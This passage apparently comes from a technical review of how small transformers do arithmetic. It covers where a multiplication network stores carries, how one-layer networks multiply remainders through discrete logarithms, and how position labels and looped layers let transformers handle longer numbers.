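A similar test of the attention tree would be simple in principle. In 8331 × 5015, the pair $a_1b_1$ contributes 3·1 = 3 to column 2. If a researcher replaced the stored pair with one for 3·2 = 6, the running sum should rise from 19 to 22, and $c_2$ should change from 9 to 2. This is harder in practice because a single position may hold up to four pairs, and the researcher would have to replace one head's output without changing the rest of that position's state. If $c_2$ changed as predicted for many different pairs, that would be good evidence that the network uses its stored pairs as partial products.

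## Where a trained transformer keeps the carry

Satariyan and colleagues swapped internal states between problems to find where a multiplying transformer keeps its carries. Their October 2026 study uses the six-layer network that learned four-digit multiplication once there were spaces between the digits. The network writes only the product, starting with the highest digit, so it must handle most of the carries before it has written much of the answer. A version that wrote out its steps was more accurate, but its carries would have been in the text, leaving little to find inside the network.

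### Carries of up to 35

In multiplication, a carry can take dozens of values. The first four column sums of 9999 × 9999 are 81, 162, 243 and 324. Column 0 passes on 8, which makes column 1 add up to 170 and pass on 17. Column 2 then adds up to 260 and passes on 26, and column 3 adds up to 350 and passes on 35. No other pair of four-digit numbers produces a larger carry in any column, so continuing the calculation gives the limit for each:

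| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest incoming carry | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 27 | 18 | 9 |

The largest carry in Satariyan and colleagues' data is 30.

### A ring at the space before each digit

Satariyan and colleagues write the product of 123 and 456 as `0 0 0 5 6 0 8 8`. The network predicts the 6 in column 3 at the space between the 5 and the 6, which they call the prediction slot of column 3. Every space enters the network with the same code, so a slot can get information about the problem only through attention.

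The researchers recorded the state of the residual stream, a list of 256 numbers, at each slot after each of the six blocks, numbered 0 to 5. To plot these states, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most, and diffusion maps, which keep chains of close neighbours together and so suit curved shapes.

After block 3, the states at column 3's slot form a ring, ordered by the incoming carry. After block 5, that order is gone and the states group by output digit, so the network seems to turn the carry into a digit in its last two blocks. Only the carry's last digit affects the output digit, so carries of 5, 15 and 25 all have the same effect. Satariyan and colleagues, however, describe the angle around the ring as giving the full carry.

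Satariyan and colleagues also grouped problems by how many columns receive a carry. The states at each slot form a short arc for problems with no carries, such as 1021 × 1022, and a nearly closed ring for problems with seven, such as 5176 × 9739. In their interpretation, the ring is a dial, and problems with more carries fill more of it because they have more different carry values.

The arcs must reflect something besides the carry, because if the angle depended only on the carry, problems without carries would all sit at one point. The clearest rings are in columns 3 to 7, while columns 0 to 2 form arcs or partial rings. Satariyan and colleagues attribute this to a narrower range of carries in columns 0 to 2, but the carry into column 2 can reach 17, while the carry into column 7 can reach only 9. Column 7 has no partial products, so its digit equals its carry, and its ring could be the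 circle on which the network arranges digits. All of these plots come from one trained network, so it's unclear how much the shapes vary between training runs.

### Swapping states between matched problems

The ring shows that the slot contains information about the carry. To test whether the network uses this information, Satariyan and colleagues applied activation patching. They ran the network on one problem, the source, and saved its internal states. They then ran it on another problem, the target, replaced one state with the corresponding saved state, and checked whether the answer changed.

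Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch can reveal only the effect of what differs between the two inputs. Two random products differ in nearly everything, including the column sum, so a changed digit would say little about the carry. Satariyan and colleagues therefore paired problems with the same column sum but different carries. These two problems would make a suitable pair for column 3:

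| | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 2566 × 1666 | 7444 × 6444 |
| Product | 4,274,956 | 47,969,136 |
| Column sum | 84 | 84 |
| Incoming carry | 10 | 5 |
| Running sum | 94 | 89 |
| Digit in column 3 | 4 | 9 |

Suppose the source's state is copied into the slot in the target problem. If the network takes its carry from there, it should compute 84 + 5 = 89 and write 9. Otherwise, it should still write 4. The score is the share of pairs in which the network writes the digit implied by the source's carry, so a position the network ignores scores about zero.

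Each target was paired with the source problem that had the closest column sum, which was an exact match in 90–96% of cases. In a check on column 4 with every block patched, matched pairs scored 85–95%, while patching in the average state of all the source problems scored about 10%, no better than guessing.

For column 3, with carries of 10 in the target and 5 in the source, replacing a state after block 0 or 1 had little effect at any position, with scores of 5–11% spread over the input digits and the answer. From block 2 on, the effect was concentrated at column 3's own slot, where the score was 46% after block 2, 67% after block 3 and 84% after block 4. Scores at every other position stayed near zero. Replacing the slot's state after block 5 is only a sanity check, because the network computes the digit from that state alone. The results for earlier blocks are more informative, because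 later blocks could still have read the original carry from another position and restored it.

Satariyan and colleagues then varied the difference between the two carries. If the source's carry is smaller by 3, the digit should drop by 3, wrapping around from 0 to 9 where necessary. In column 3, the digit changed by the expected amount in 95–100% of cases for every difference they tested. A difference of 10 is uninformative because it should leave the digit unchanged. These results make it unlikely that the patch merely disturbs the network, since a disturbance would be unlikely to shift the digit by the right amount so consistently.

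The 84% and the 95–100% are different measures. The 84% is for one pair of carries in the best of the three trained networks. The 95–100% averages two networks and counts the change from the digit before the patch. These differences might not explain the whole gap, which the paper doesn't discuss.

They repeated the patching for columns 1 to 7 in all three networks. Columns 1 and 7 reached their plateaus of 78% and 100% by block 1, but columns 2 to 6 responded only in later blocks. Column 1 is easy because its carry comes from a single partial product. Column 7's early plateau is more surprising because its carry depends on all sixteen partial products. A likely reason is that this carry is also the top digit of the answer, which the network can usually estimate from the leading digits of the factors.

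### Column 4 and its neighbour

The carry into column 4 follows a different route. Replacing the state at column 4's own slot had no effect up to block 3, but replacing it at column 5's slot after blocks 2 and 3 did, with scores of 36–39%. After block 4, column 4's slot scored 15%.

The carry into column 4 might appear first in column 5's slot because the network writes column 5 before column 4. To get column 5 right, it needs the carry out of column 4, which depends on the carry into column 4. Attention can read from earlier positions, so column 4's slot can later copy the carry from column 5's slot. Satariyan and colleagues call this a relay and report it for columns 4 and 5.

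However, the scores are low. In most pairs, replacing a single state before the last block didn't produce the source's digit. The carry may be present at both slots for part of the calculation, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, disrupting one may have no effect. If replacing both slots' states together gave a high score, it would mean that the two slots hold the carry between them. A low score would mean that the network also gets the carry from other positions. The relay is a plausible account of the timing, but Satariyan and colleagues haven't identified the attention heads that move the carry.

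### Carry or running sum?

Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge that the matched pairs can't show whether a slot contains the carry or the running sum. Because both problems have the same column sum, copying either one would give the same result. In the example, copying a carry of 5 leads to 84 + 5 = 89, and copying the running sum of 89 also leads to a 9. Keeping the running sum could be useful because it determines both the digit and the next carry. Bai and colleagues were able to read it from their two-layer network with probes.

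The experiment that would separate the two uses pairs whose column sums have different last digits. For the target 2566 × 1666, a suitable source is 5444 × 5444 = 29,637,136, which has a column sum of 72, a carry of 5 and a running sum of 77. The possible outcomes are then all different:

| What the network takes from the replaced state | Digit it should write |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| The carry, 5 | 9, from 84 + 5 |
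| The running sum, 77 | 7 |

The test should cover each block separately, because the slot might hold the carry after block 3 and the running sum after block 4.

Some of the existing evidence favours the carry. Column 3's sum can reach 324 but its carry only 26, so states that contained only the running sum would not line up around a ring in order of carry. The test scores also weakly suggest that the slot holds the carry. If it held the running sum, nearly every pair with unequal column sums would fail the test, so scores could hardly exceed the share of pairs with equal sums. The reported scores of 95–100% are slightly above that share, which is 90–96%, but the paper gives the share as a range across columns and not for these particular runs. Scoring the unequal pairs separately would be a small version of the missing experiment and wouldn't need any new training.

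A result of 7 would still be somewhat ambiguous, because replacing the whole state would also move a carry and a column sum stored separately in the same slot. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show how easily this can mislead. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three small numbers and used swaps to test whether each layer held the numbers separately, the sum of two, or the total. The total passed the test at every layer, even early ones where the network hadn't added anything yet, because the swapped part of the state was large enough to contain all the information the answer depended on.

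They could tell these cases apart because they also tried swapping the numbers one at a time. This worked up to layer 4 but not at layer 11, by which point the network had finished adding. The equivalent in the multiplication network would be to look for a smaller part of the slot's state that changes the carry without changing the column sum.

### The middle digits come last

Satariyan and colleagues' network learned its digits from the outside in, and the order was the same in all three training runs. A network with middling exact-match accuracy has therefore learned several digits well but still gets a few wrong.

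The paper calls this carry-chain order, which is a little misleading. Carries run from the units to the top digit, so column 7 is at the end of the longest chain, yet the network learns it among the first. The paper also links the order to the number of digit pairs in each column, but it counts one pair in column 7, which has none. A better explanation is that the digits at both ends are easier to learn, because the lowest depend on few partial products and the highest depend mostly on the rough size of the factors.

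Transformers learn simpler problems in a similar order. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers that multiplied a 40- or 50-digit number by a single digit learned the digits of the answer from both ends at once. Each column in that task has at most one partial product, so the order can't be caused by the middle columns having more products to add.

Qiu and colleagues tracked a network's loss on different kinds of columns as it learned to multiply five-digit numbers by one digit. The network first learned the products that didn't produce a carry. The last columns it learned were those that both receive a carry and pass one on, and their loss was the noisiest. The multiplication 47134 × 9 = 424206 has several such columns in a row.

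### Errors of one

After training, Satariyan and colleagues' network usually makes its errors in column 3 or 4, and the wrong digit is almost always off by exactly one. They suggest that the network may estimate the carry one too high or one too low, or that it may have the right carry but make a small angular error when it produces the digit, since neighbouring digits are next to each other on its circle of digit codes. Both explanations also predict some errors of nine, because a shift of one place on the circle can turn a 9 into a 0 or the reverse. About a tenth of these shifts should produce errors of nine, but the paper doesn't discuss them.

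Research on addition suggests a way to decide between the two. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They compared its errors with a weighted total of the columns to the right, whose whole part is the carry. For 2566 × 1666, the equivalent total for column 3 is

$$\frac{102}{10}+\frac{72}{100}+\frac{36}{1000}=10.956$$

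The correct carry is 10, but the total is only 0.044 below 11. If a network estimates this total slightly too high, it will carry 11 and write 5 instead of 4.

Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors were most common where the total was close to a whole number and rarest halfway between two whole numbers. A model that assumes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the network's estimate fits the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80). Wen and colleagues recalculated the digits from the values their probes decoded from the network's final state, and got 86.7% of them right. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing its column sum raised it only to 90.5%. Both results suggest that the carry is the main source of error.

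*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found similar borderline errors when commercial language models from 2025 added two numbers. The models sometimes carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind.

These results don't settle the question for the multiplication network, which is far smaller and places 0 and 9 side by side on a closed circle, whereas Qwen3-4B places them far apart. The same analysis would work on the errors the multiplication network has already made. If the carry causes them, they should cluster where the weighted total is close to a whole number, with the output digit too high when the total is just below that number and too low when it is just above. If the digit circle causes them, they should be about equally common at every distance from a whole number.

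## How one-layer networks multiply remainders

A network has no carries to handle if each number is a single symbol and it only has to output the remainder of the product, ab mod n. For example, 5 × 6 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. One-layer networks learn this task with an algorithm that has little in common with long multiplication, and researchers understand it much better than they understand how networks multiply multi-digit numbers.

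Each number has its own token, so the network starts with no information about the numbers' size or order. Nothing in the input makes 5 closer to 6 than to 90. The network has to learn any such structure from the training problems.

### Learning long after memorising

Networks trained on remainders usually show grokking in the strict sense. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) define grokking as late generalisation, in which training accuracy soon reaches 100% while test accuracy stays low, often at 0%, and reaches 100% only much later. Zarechnev's small adder also had a long plateau, but during it the network hadn't yet learned its training problems.

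The usual explanation involves weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. A network can memorise its examples quickly, but this takes large weights. A general method works with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards it.

The network changes more gradually inside than its accuracy does. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) note in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the parts of the general method form before the test loss drops. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found the same gradual change without a neural network or gradient descent. Their program fits a standard statistical predictor, measures which directions in the input most affect the predictor's output, stretches the input along those directions and fits again. It got every training problem right from the first round, but its test loss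 didn't improve for about eight rounds. During those rounds, the regular pattern it needed was emerging steadily.

### Adding by rotation

Researchers first worked out the algorithm for addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* shows that a small transformer turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating. Rotation gives the remainder because each full turn returns to the starting point. On a clock with seven hours, moving 5 steps from 0 and then 6 more ends at 4, which is 11 mod 7.

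The network's code for a number contains the cosine and sine of its angle. For a frequency k, the angle of a is ωa with ω = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus. Two rotations combine through a standard identity:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

The output step then scores every candidate answer c by how well its angle matches:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k A_k \cos\bigl(\omega_k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

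Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but with p = 113 and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would still score 0.998. Higher frequencies separate these neighbours better by moving them further around the circle. The networks used three to eight frequencies, according to the summary in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). Ablation, which removes parts of the network to see what fails, confirmed the account.

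Later work found that networks can learn methods other than rotation for this task under different training settings. Rotation also occurs outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric addition in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### Turning products into sums

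Multiplication becomes addition if the network replaces each number with its logarithm. For remainders, the discrete logarithm plays this role. Take the powers of 3 modulo 7:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Every number from 1 to 6 appears once, so 3 is called a generator. The next power, 3⁶, is 1 again. Each number's exponent is its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms. For 2 × 4, the logarithms add up to 2 + 4 = 6, and 3⁶ is 1, which matches 8 mod 7. For 5 × 6, they add up to 5 + 3 = 8. The powers repeat every six steps, so 8 counts as 2, and 3² is 2.

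Every prime modulus p has a generator, a number whose powers give every nonzero remainder. The exponent that produces a remainder is its logarithm, and multiplying two remainders adds their logarithms modulo p − 1. A network that learns these logarithms can therefore multiply on the same kind of clock it would use for addition. Zero is not a power of the generator, so it has no logarithm and the network must handle it separately.

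### A clock with 112 steps

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. The network has four attention heads, 512 hidden units and about 226,000 parameters. Nguyen left out zero, trained on 30% of the 12,544 pairs of numbers from 1 to 112, and tested on the rest. The network memorised the training problems by epoch 500, then grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000 and got every test problem right.

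The network had about 18 parameters for every entry in the multiplication table, more than enough to memorise it, so its size can't explain why it found a general method. It stores a much smaller table instead, with a logarithm for each of the 112 numbers. Because it doesn't calculate logarithms, this approach can't extend to, say, a 2,048-bit prime, which has far too many remainders for each to have its own token.

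Nguyen compared the network's number codes with two sets of waves. The ordinary set rises and falls as the numbers run 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the other, he first put the numbers in order of their logarithms to base 3, so that they run 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on. He then did the same for the activity of the hidden units:

| Measure | Ordinary order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the codes on few frequencies (Gini coefficient, 0 = even, 1 = concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
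| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 completes half a turn per step, so it only distinguishes even logarithms from odd ones. If all four frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answers about 3.1.

These frequency numbers depend on the choice of 3 as the generator. Another generator would relabel them but leave four peaks.

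Nguyen found similarly sparse codes for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven frequencies each. For 113, he reports the mechanism in about 80% of training runs, each with a different random starting point. He calls the mechanism universal, which is too strong because about a fifth of the runs don't show it.

### Why the same weights can look dense

Before Nguyen's paper, Furuta and colleagues had analysed a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 97 and reported that it uses all frequencies about equally. They used ordinary order. The example with 7 shows what happens to a simple wave in that order. A cosine that completes one turn as the logarithm goes from 0 to 6 has these values:

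| Order | Numbers | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 |
| Ordinary | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1 |

The first row of values is a smooth wave, and the second is the same wave with its points shuffled. Describing the shuffled version takes many ordinary waves. A classical result about Gauss sums shows that, for any prime, the cosine and sine of one logarithmic frequency together have exactly the same energy at every ordinary frequency except zero. A logarithm-based code in ordinary order should therefore spread its energy evenly over these frequencies, though a table of random codes would also look fairly even.

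The same reasoning may also explain why Furuta and colleagues found that cosines dominate over sines. A wave with an even logarithmic frequency has the same value at a and p − a, so in ordinary order it consists only of cosines, while a wave with an odd frequency consists only of sines. Three of the four frequencies in Nguyen's network are even. If most of the frequencies in Furuta and colleagues' network were even too, they would produce the cosine bias.

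The choice of basis, meaning the set of waves, determined whether researchers could see the algorithm. A network with a flat spectrum may still use a simple method, one that looks simple only in another order. But there are so many possible orders that some will make noise look regular. Nguyen's result avoids this problem because number theory fixes the order in advance, and that order fits nearly every hidden unit. A researcher still has to know or guess the right mathematics first, which is harder when a network's method is unknown.

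### An algorithm that was already known

Nguyen also mistakenly claims that Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) reported the dense spectrum in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* and analysed it in ordinary order. They wrote down a solution based on discrete logarithms, put the weights of a trained network in logarithmic order, and found that its hidden units were periodic in that order. Nguyen acknowledges the logarithm in their solution when reviewing earlier work. The confusion may have arisen because their solution spreads its hidden units over all frequencies, even though each unit uses only one.

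Their network has one hidden layer, which squares its inputs, and the solution shows how squaring produces the rotation. Write α, β and γ for the logarithms of a, b and a candidate answer c. For a hidden unit with frequency ω and random phases ψ and φ, the weights are, up to scale:

$$\text{from } a:\ \cos(\omega\alpha+\psi),\qquad \text{from } b:\ \cos(\omega\beta+\varphi),\qquad \text{to } c:\ \cos(\omega\gamma+\psi+\varphi)$$

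The unit adds its two inputs and squares the sum. The result contains twice the product of the two cosines, and hence the term cos(ω(α+β) + ψ + φ). Multiplying this by the output weight leaves a term in which the phases cancel:

$$\tfrac12\cos\bigl(\omega(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)\bigr)$$

This is the clock's score for c. The other terms still contain random phases, so they average out if there are enough hidden units. One extra unit switches on when either factor is zero and raises the score for the answer 0.

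Doshi and colleagues compared this solution with a trained network that had 500 hidden units and multiplied modulo 97. Mallinar and colleagues independently found the same hidden order that year, modulo 61, in both their non-neural program and a small squaring network. The internal patterns had no obvious structure until they reordered the numbers by logarithm. Nguyen shows that the algorithm also appears in a standard transformer, where earlier evidence seemed to point to something less orderly.

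Doshi and colleagues also suggest that networks of this kind learn any operation on remainders that has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), which is addition with relabelled inputs and outputs. Multiplication has this form because g₁ and g₂ can be logarithms and h can raise their base to the resulting sum. They have experimental support for this rule but no proof.

### What the causal evidence covers

Nguyen examined the weights and the activity of the hidden units but reports no causal tests, in which he would have removed or replaced parts of the network, so his evidence for multiplication is weaker than the evidence for addition. Removing frequency 47, one of the four he found, would be a good test. The logarithms of c and 113 − c differ by 56, so the components at frequencies 2, 8 and 56 are the same for both numbers, and only the component at frequency 47 differs. Without it, the network should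 give the negative of the correct answer about half the time, for example 105 instead of 8 for 2 × 4.

Two earlier experiments did intervene, but they tested what helps a network learn rather than what a trained network uses. Mallinar and colleagues mixed the input codes with a random matrix whose entries depend only on how far apart two numbers are in logarithmic order. Networks trained on 17.5% of the problems then reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks given ordinary inputs did not reach it within 3,000. Since the entries were otherwise random, the logarithmic order itself must have helped.

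Furuta and colleagues took a transformer that had grokked addition, froze its attention and feedforward layers, and trained only new input and output codes for multiplication. This sped up learning, as did using frozen layers from a multiplication network to learn addition. Freezing the addition network's input codes instead made multiplication harder to learn. The logarithm account predicts both results, because the two tasks need the same rotations but different angles for each number. But frozen attention and feedforward layers from a subtraction network made even subtraction harder to learn, so this test doesn't reliably show whether two tasks share an algorithm.

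### When numbers have no inverse

The logarithm no longer covers all nonzero numbers if n is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. For example, multiplication modulo 10 gives the units digit of a product. Both 2 × 3 and 2 × 8 end in 6, so you can't tell from the 6 whether 2 was multiplied by 3 or 8. No digit times 2 ends in 1, so 2 has no inverse.

The usual scoring rule also fails when a candidate answer c has no inverse. According to Chughtai and colleagues, networks that learn invertible operations score c by testing whether a·b·c⁻¹ is 1, but c⁻¹ doesn't exist when c is a number like 2.

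Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, propose that networks get around this by sorting the numbers into classes. All numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with n belong together, and each class has its own version of 1. For the units digit the classes are:

| Greatest common divisor with 10 | Digits | Digit that acts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 1 |
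| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying an even digit by 6 gives a number that ends in the same digit, as in 6 × 8 = 48. Within the even class, 2 is therefore the local inverse of 8, because 8 × 2 = 16 ends in 6. To find the units digit of 7 × 4, the network would first identify the class of the answer, which is even. It would then score 8 by multiplying 7 × 4 by 2, the local inverse of 8. The result, 56, ends in 6, so 8 passes. The digit 4 is its own local inverse, and 7 × 4 × 4 = 112 ends in 2, so 4 fails.

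Chen and colleagues, who don't make the connection to units digits, mainly studied n = 165 = 3 × 5 × 11 and included every number from 0 to 164. They trained a one-layer transformer like Nguyen's on 30% of the table. The numbers fall into eight classes, and the network's codes look irregular until they are grouped by class and correctly ordered within each class.

A few frequencies then explain at least 94% of the variation in each of the five largest classes. Chen and colleagues also found that related classes reuse frequencies, and suggest that the network builds larger classes from the cycles for individual primes. Their counts support this idea more strongly than they point out. Suppose the network used one frequency for the prime 3, three for 5 and four for 11. A number divisible by 3 always has remainder 0 modulo 3, so its class would need only the frequencies for 5 and 11, and so on:

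| Shared factor with 165 | Numbers in the class | Frequencies available | Frequencies used | Expected from the primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 79 | 8 | 1 + 3 + 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 39 | 7 | 3 + 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 19 | 5 | 1 + 4 |
| 11 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 + 3 |
| 15 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The match is exact in all five classes. This suggests a simpler description, in which the network works with the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11 in parallel and treats zero separately for each. The eight classes then record which of the three remainders are zero. For units digits, the network would use remainders modulo 2 and 5. In 7 × 4, the remainders modulo 2 are 1 and 0, whose product is 0, and the remainders modulo 5 are 2 and 4, whose product is 3 modulo 5. The units digit is therefore 8, the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The counts come from one trained network, so checking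 which primes each frequency belongs to would be a better test.

Chen and colleagues' evidence for the sorting step is that one head's attention pattern changes in blocks that line up with the classes, while the other three heads have finer periodic patterns. The researchers take this as a sign that the first head directs information to the right class. But a version of the network without attention learned faster and did just as well, so the task doesn't require attention for sorting.

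For the last step, Chen and colleagues calculated the scores that local inverses would produce and compared them with the network's actual scores. The calculated scores explain 71% to 99% of the variation in the actual ones. The fit is worst for products of two invertible numbers, where ordinary inverses exist and the older account should apply unchanged. Something else must therefore contribute to the scores, and it isn't specific to numbers without inverses. The researchers describe all their evidence as "only correlational" and plan ablations and activation patching.

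Their account covers only moduli without a repeated prime factor. That includes 10 but not 100, the modulus that gives the last two digits of a product. Modulo 100, 10 × 10 gives 0, and a class that contains 10 has no number that acts as 1 does in multiplication.

In long multiplication, this method could produce only $c_0$, because the other digits also depend on column sums and carries. Bai and colleagues' network encodes digits around a circle in numerical order, which suits addition.

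## Transformers on longer numbers than they were trained on

The transformers described so far were tested only on numbers of the lengths they were trained on. Such networks usually fail when the numbers get even slightly longer. In longer numbers, the digits that must be combined are at new distances from each other, and multiplying them also takes more computation.

### What breaks at the next length

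When two four-digit numbers are written units first with a multiplication sign between them, matching digits are five positions apart. With five-digit numbers, they are six apart. If a transformer trained only on four-digit pairs has a head that learned to attend five positions back, then on five-digit pairs that head attends from $b_1$ to $a_2$ instead of $a_1$.

Many transformers also learn a separate code for each position. A four-digit problem with its equals sign and answer fills 18 positions, and a five-digit problem fills 22. Training on four-digit problems never adjusts the codes for positions 19 to 22, so those codes keep their random starting values.

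Longer numbers also make the arithmetic harder, because the middle columns add more partial products and pass on larger carries. Multiplying two four-digit numbers never produces a carry above 35, so training on them includes no larger carries. Writing the answer from the units digit up helps with carries, but it doesn't reduce the number of digit pairs in a column, and a fixed set of layers and heads can gather only a limited number of pairs.

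### One label for each place value

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, dealt with the distances by giving digits of equal place value the same position label. For 653 + 49 = 702, with zero padding and the answer written units first, the labels could be:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

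All the tens digits have label 7, however far apart they are. Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder lines up its digits in much the same way, but here the labels start from a random number in each training problem, so short problems train the labels that longer ones will need. The labels stop at a preset maximum, which puts a hard limit on the length of the numbers.

A one-layer network with four heads, trained on sums of up to 30 digits, got over 95% of 200-digit sums exactly right in the median run. Its labels didn't allow longer sums. Training on sums of up to 10 digits was enough to reach 70 digits. Extra layers didn't help, and networks with six layers did slightly worse than those with one to five, perhaps because deeper networks learn shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths.

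The attention patterns of a smaller, two-head version suggest how it handles carries. When it writes the 7 in 702, one head attends to the hundreds digits, 6 and 0. The other attends to the tens digits, 5 and 4, and to the 0 already written below them. Since 5 + 4 is 9 but the written digit is 0, a carry must have come into the tens column, and another must go out to the hundreds. Reading the carry from the last written digit in this way would also work in Zarechnev's adder.

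For multiplication, Cho and colleagues kept the second factor at two digits. One-layer networks couldn't learn even the training problems. Networks with two or more layers, trained on first factors of up to 40 digits, also worked at 100 digits and beyond without writing any steps. Cho and colleagues proved that two layers with ten heads in total are enough, by working out suitable weights by hand. If the network keeps d numbers at each position, with d at least 46, their construction handles first factors of up to

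$$2^{\lfloor (d-34)/6 \rfloor} - 3$$

digits. A width of 94 is therefore enough for 1,021 digits, though the proof doesn't show that training would find these weights.

A two-digit factor makes the problem much easier, because no column has more than two partial products and no carry exceeds 17. The network can then work out each carry from a few nearby digits. For example, in 8331 × 15 = 124965, suppose the network has written the four lowest digits and needs $c_4$, the carry into column 4. The products in column 3 add up to 43 and its digit is 4, so the carry into it was 1 or 11. The products in column 2 add up to 18, so the carry out of it can only be 1, 2 or 3. The carry into column 3 was therefore 1, which makes the running sum 44 and $c_4$ equal to 4. The same reasoning works however long the first factor is, but it stops working if both factors grow, because the number of products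 per column then grows too.

### Abacus embeddings and repeated layers

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same labels in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. Their Abacus embeddings label each digit by its position, counting from the start of its number. Since they write numbers units first, digits with the same label have the same place value. Here too, the count starts from a random number during training.

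Abacus embeddings can be combined with a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times and so gets more depth from the same parameters. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, a standard network with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on longer addition problems, with numbers of up to 100 digits. Looping the layers and feeding the original input back in at every layer raised this to 99.1%. The best design ran eight layers twice.

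Multiplication went less well. A network that ran four layers four times became nearly perfect at multiplying numbers of up to 15 digits, the longest in its training data. McLeish and colleagues list multiplication among the tasks where they show length generalisation, but this result covers only lengths seen in training.

Their loop also runs a fixed number of times, so the network gets no deeper for longer numbers. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) let the number of repeats grow with the length of the problem in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*. Binary addition suits this design because about n repeats of one small step complete an n-digit sum, as in the ReLU adder of Kratsios and colleagues.

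The training data contain the problem, the answer and the number of repeats, but no intermediate results. The network must finish a 12-digit sum after 12 repeats and an 11-digit sum after 11. Since the same layers must produce finished answers after different numbers of repeats, training favours a step that the network can reuse.

For addition, the repeated block has three layers of width 256, or about 2.4 million parameters by the standard formula. After training on sums of fewer than 20 digits, the network was almost perfect on sums ten digits longer than the longest in training, where an ordinary transformer failed. In the main tests, the researchers gave the network the correct number of repeats. Without that number, the network can run up to a set maximum of repeats and output the answer with the highest confidence score.

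*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) gives an example of a reusable step inside a looped network, though its task is following chains of relations, not arithmetic. The position the network attends to moves forward by one token per repeat, and it keeps moving beyond 12 steps, the length of the longest chain in training. Addition is still the main task in some newer work on looping. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) mainly studies binary addition, with fewer than 20 digits in training and up to 60 in tests.

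### Three labels for every digit

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, got both factors to grow, which they say no earlier study had managed, including those of McLeish and Fan. Their network writes out the whole schoolbook calculation, with every number units first. For 37 × 925 it writes:

| Stage | Text | Meaning |
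|---|---|---|
| Rows | 581 + 470 + 333 | 37 × 5 = 185, 37 × 2 = 74, 37 × 9 = 333 |
| Totals | 58100 > 52900 > 52243 | 185, then 185 + 740 = 925, then 925 + 33,300 = 34,225 |

Each token has three labels, and any label that doesn't apply is set to zero. The first label matches the digits of the first factor with the digits of each row. The second matches each digit of the second factor with the row it produces and the total that includes that row. The third gives the place in the final product.

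The third label replaces the shift people make when they write each row further to the left. In the row 74, the 7 is a tens digit, but it counts as hundreds in the product, so it has the same third label as the hundreds digits of the totals. To write the 9 in 925, the network needs the 1 from 185, that 7 and a carry. It needs only a few tokens at each step, however long the factors are.

The method needs both the written steps and the labels. Without written steps, none of the networks generalised, even to new problems of the lengths they were trained on. With written steps but more general position methods instead of the labels, they got some products right, but only up to about 12 × 12 digits.

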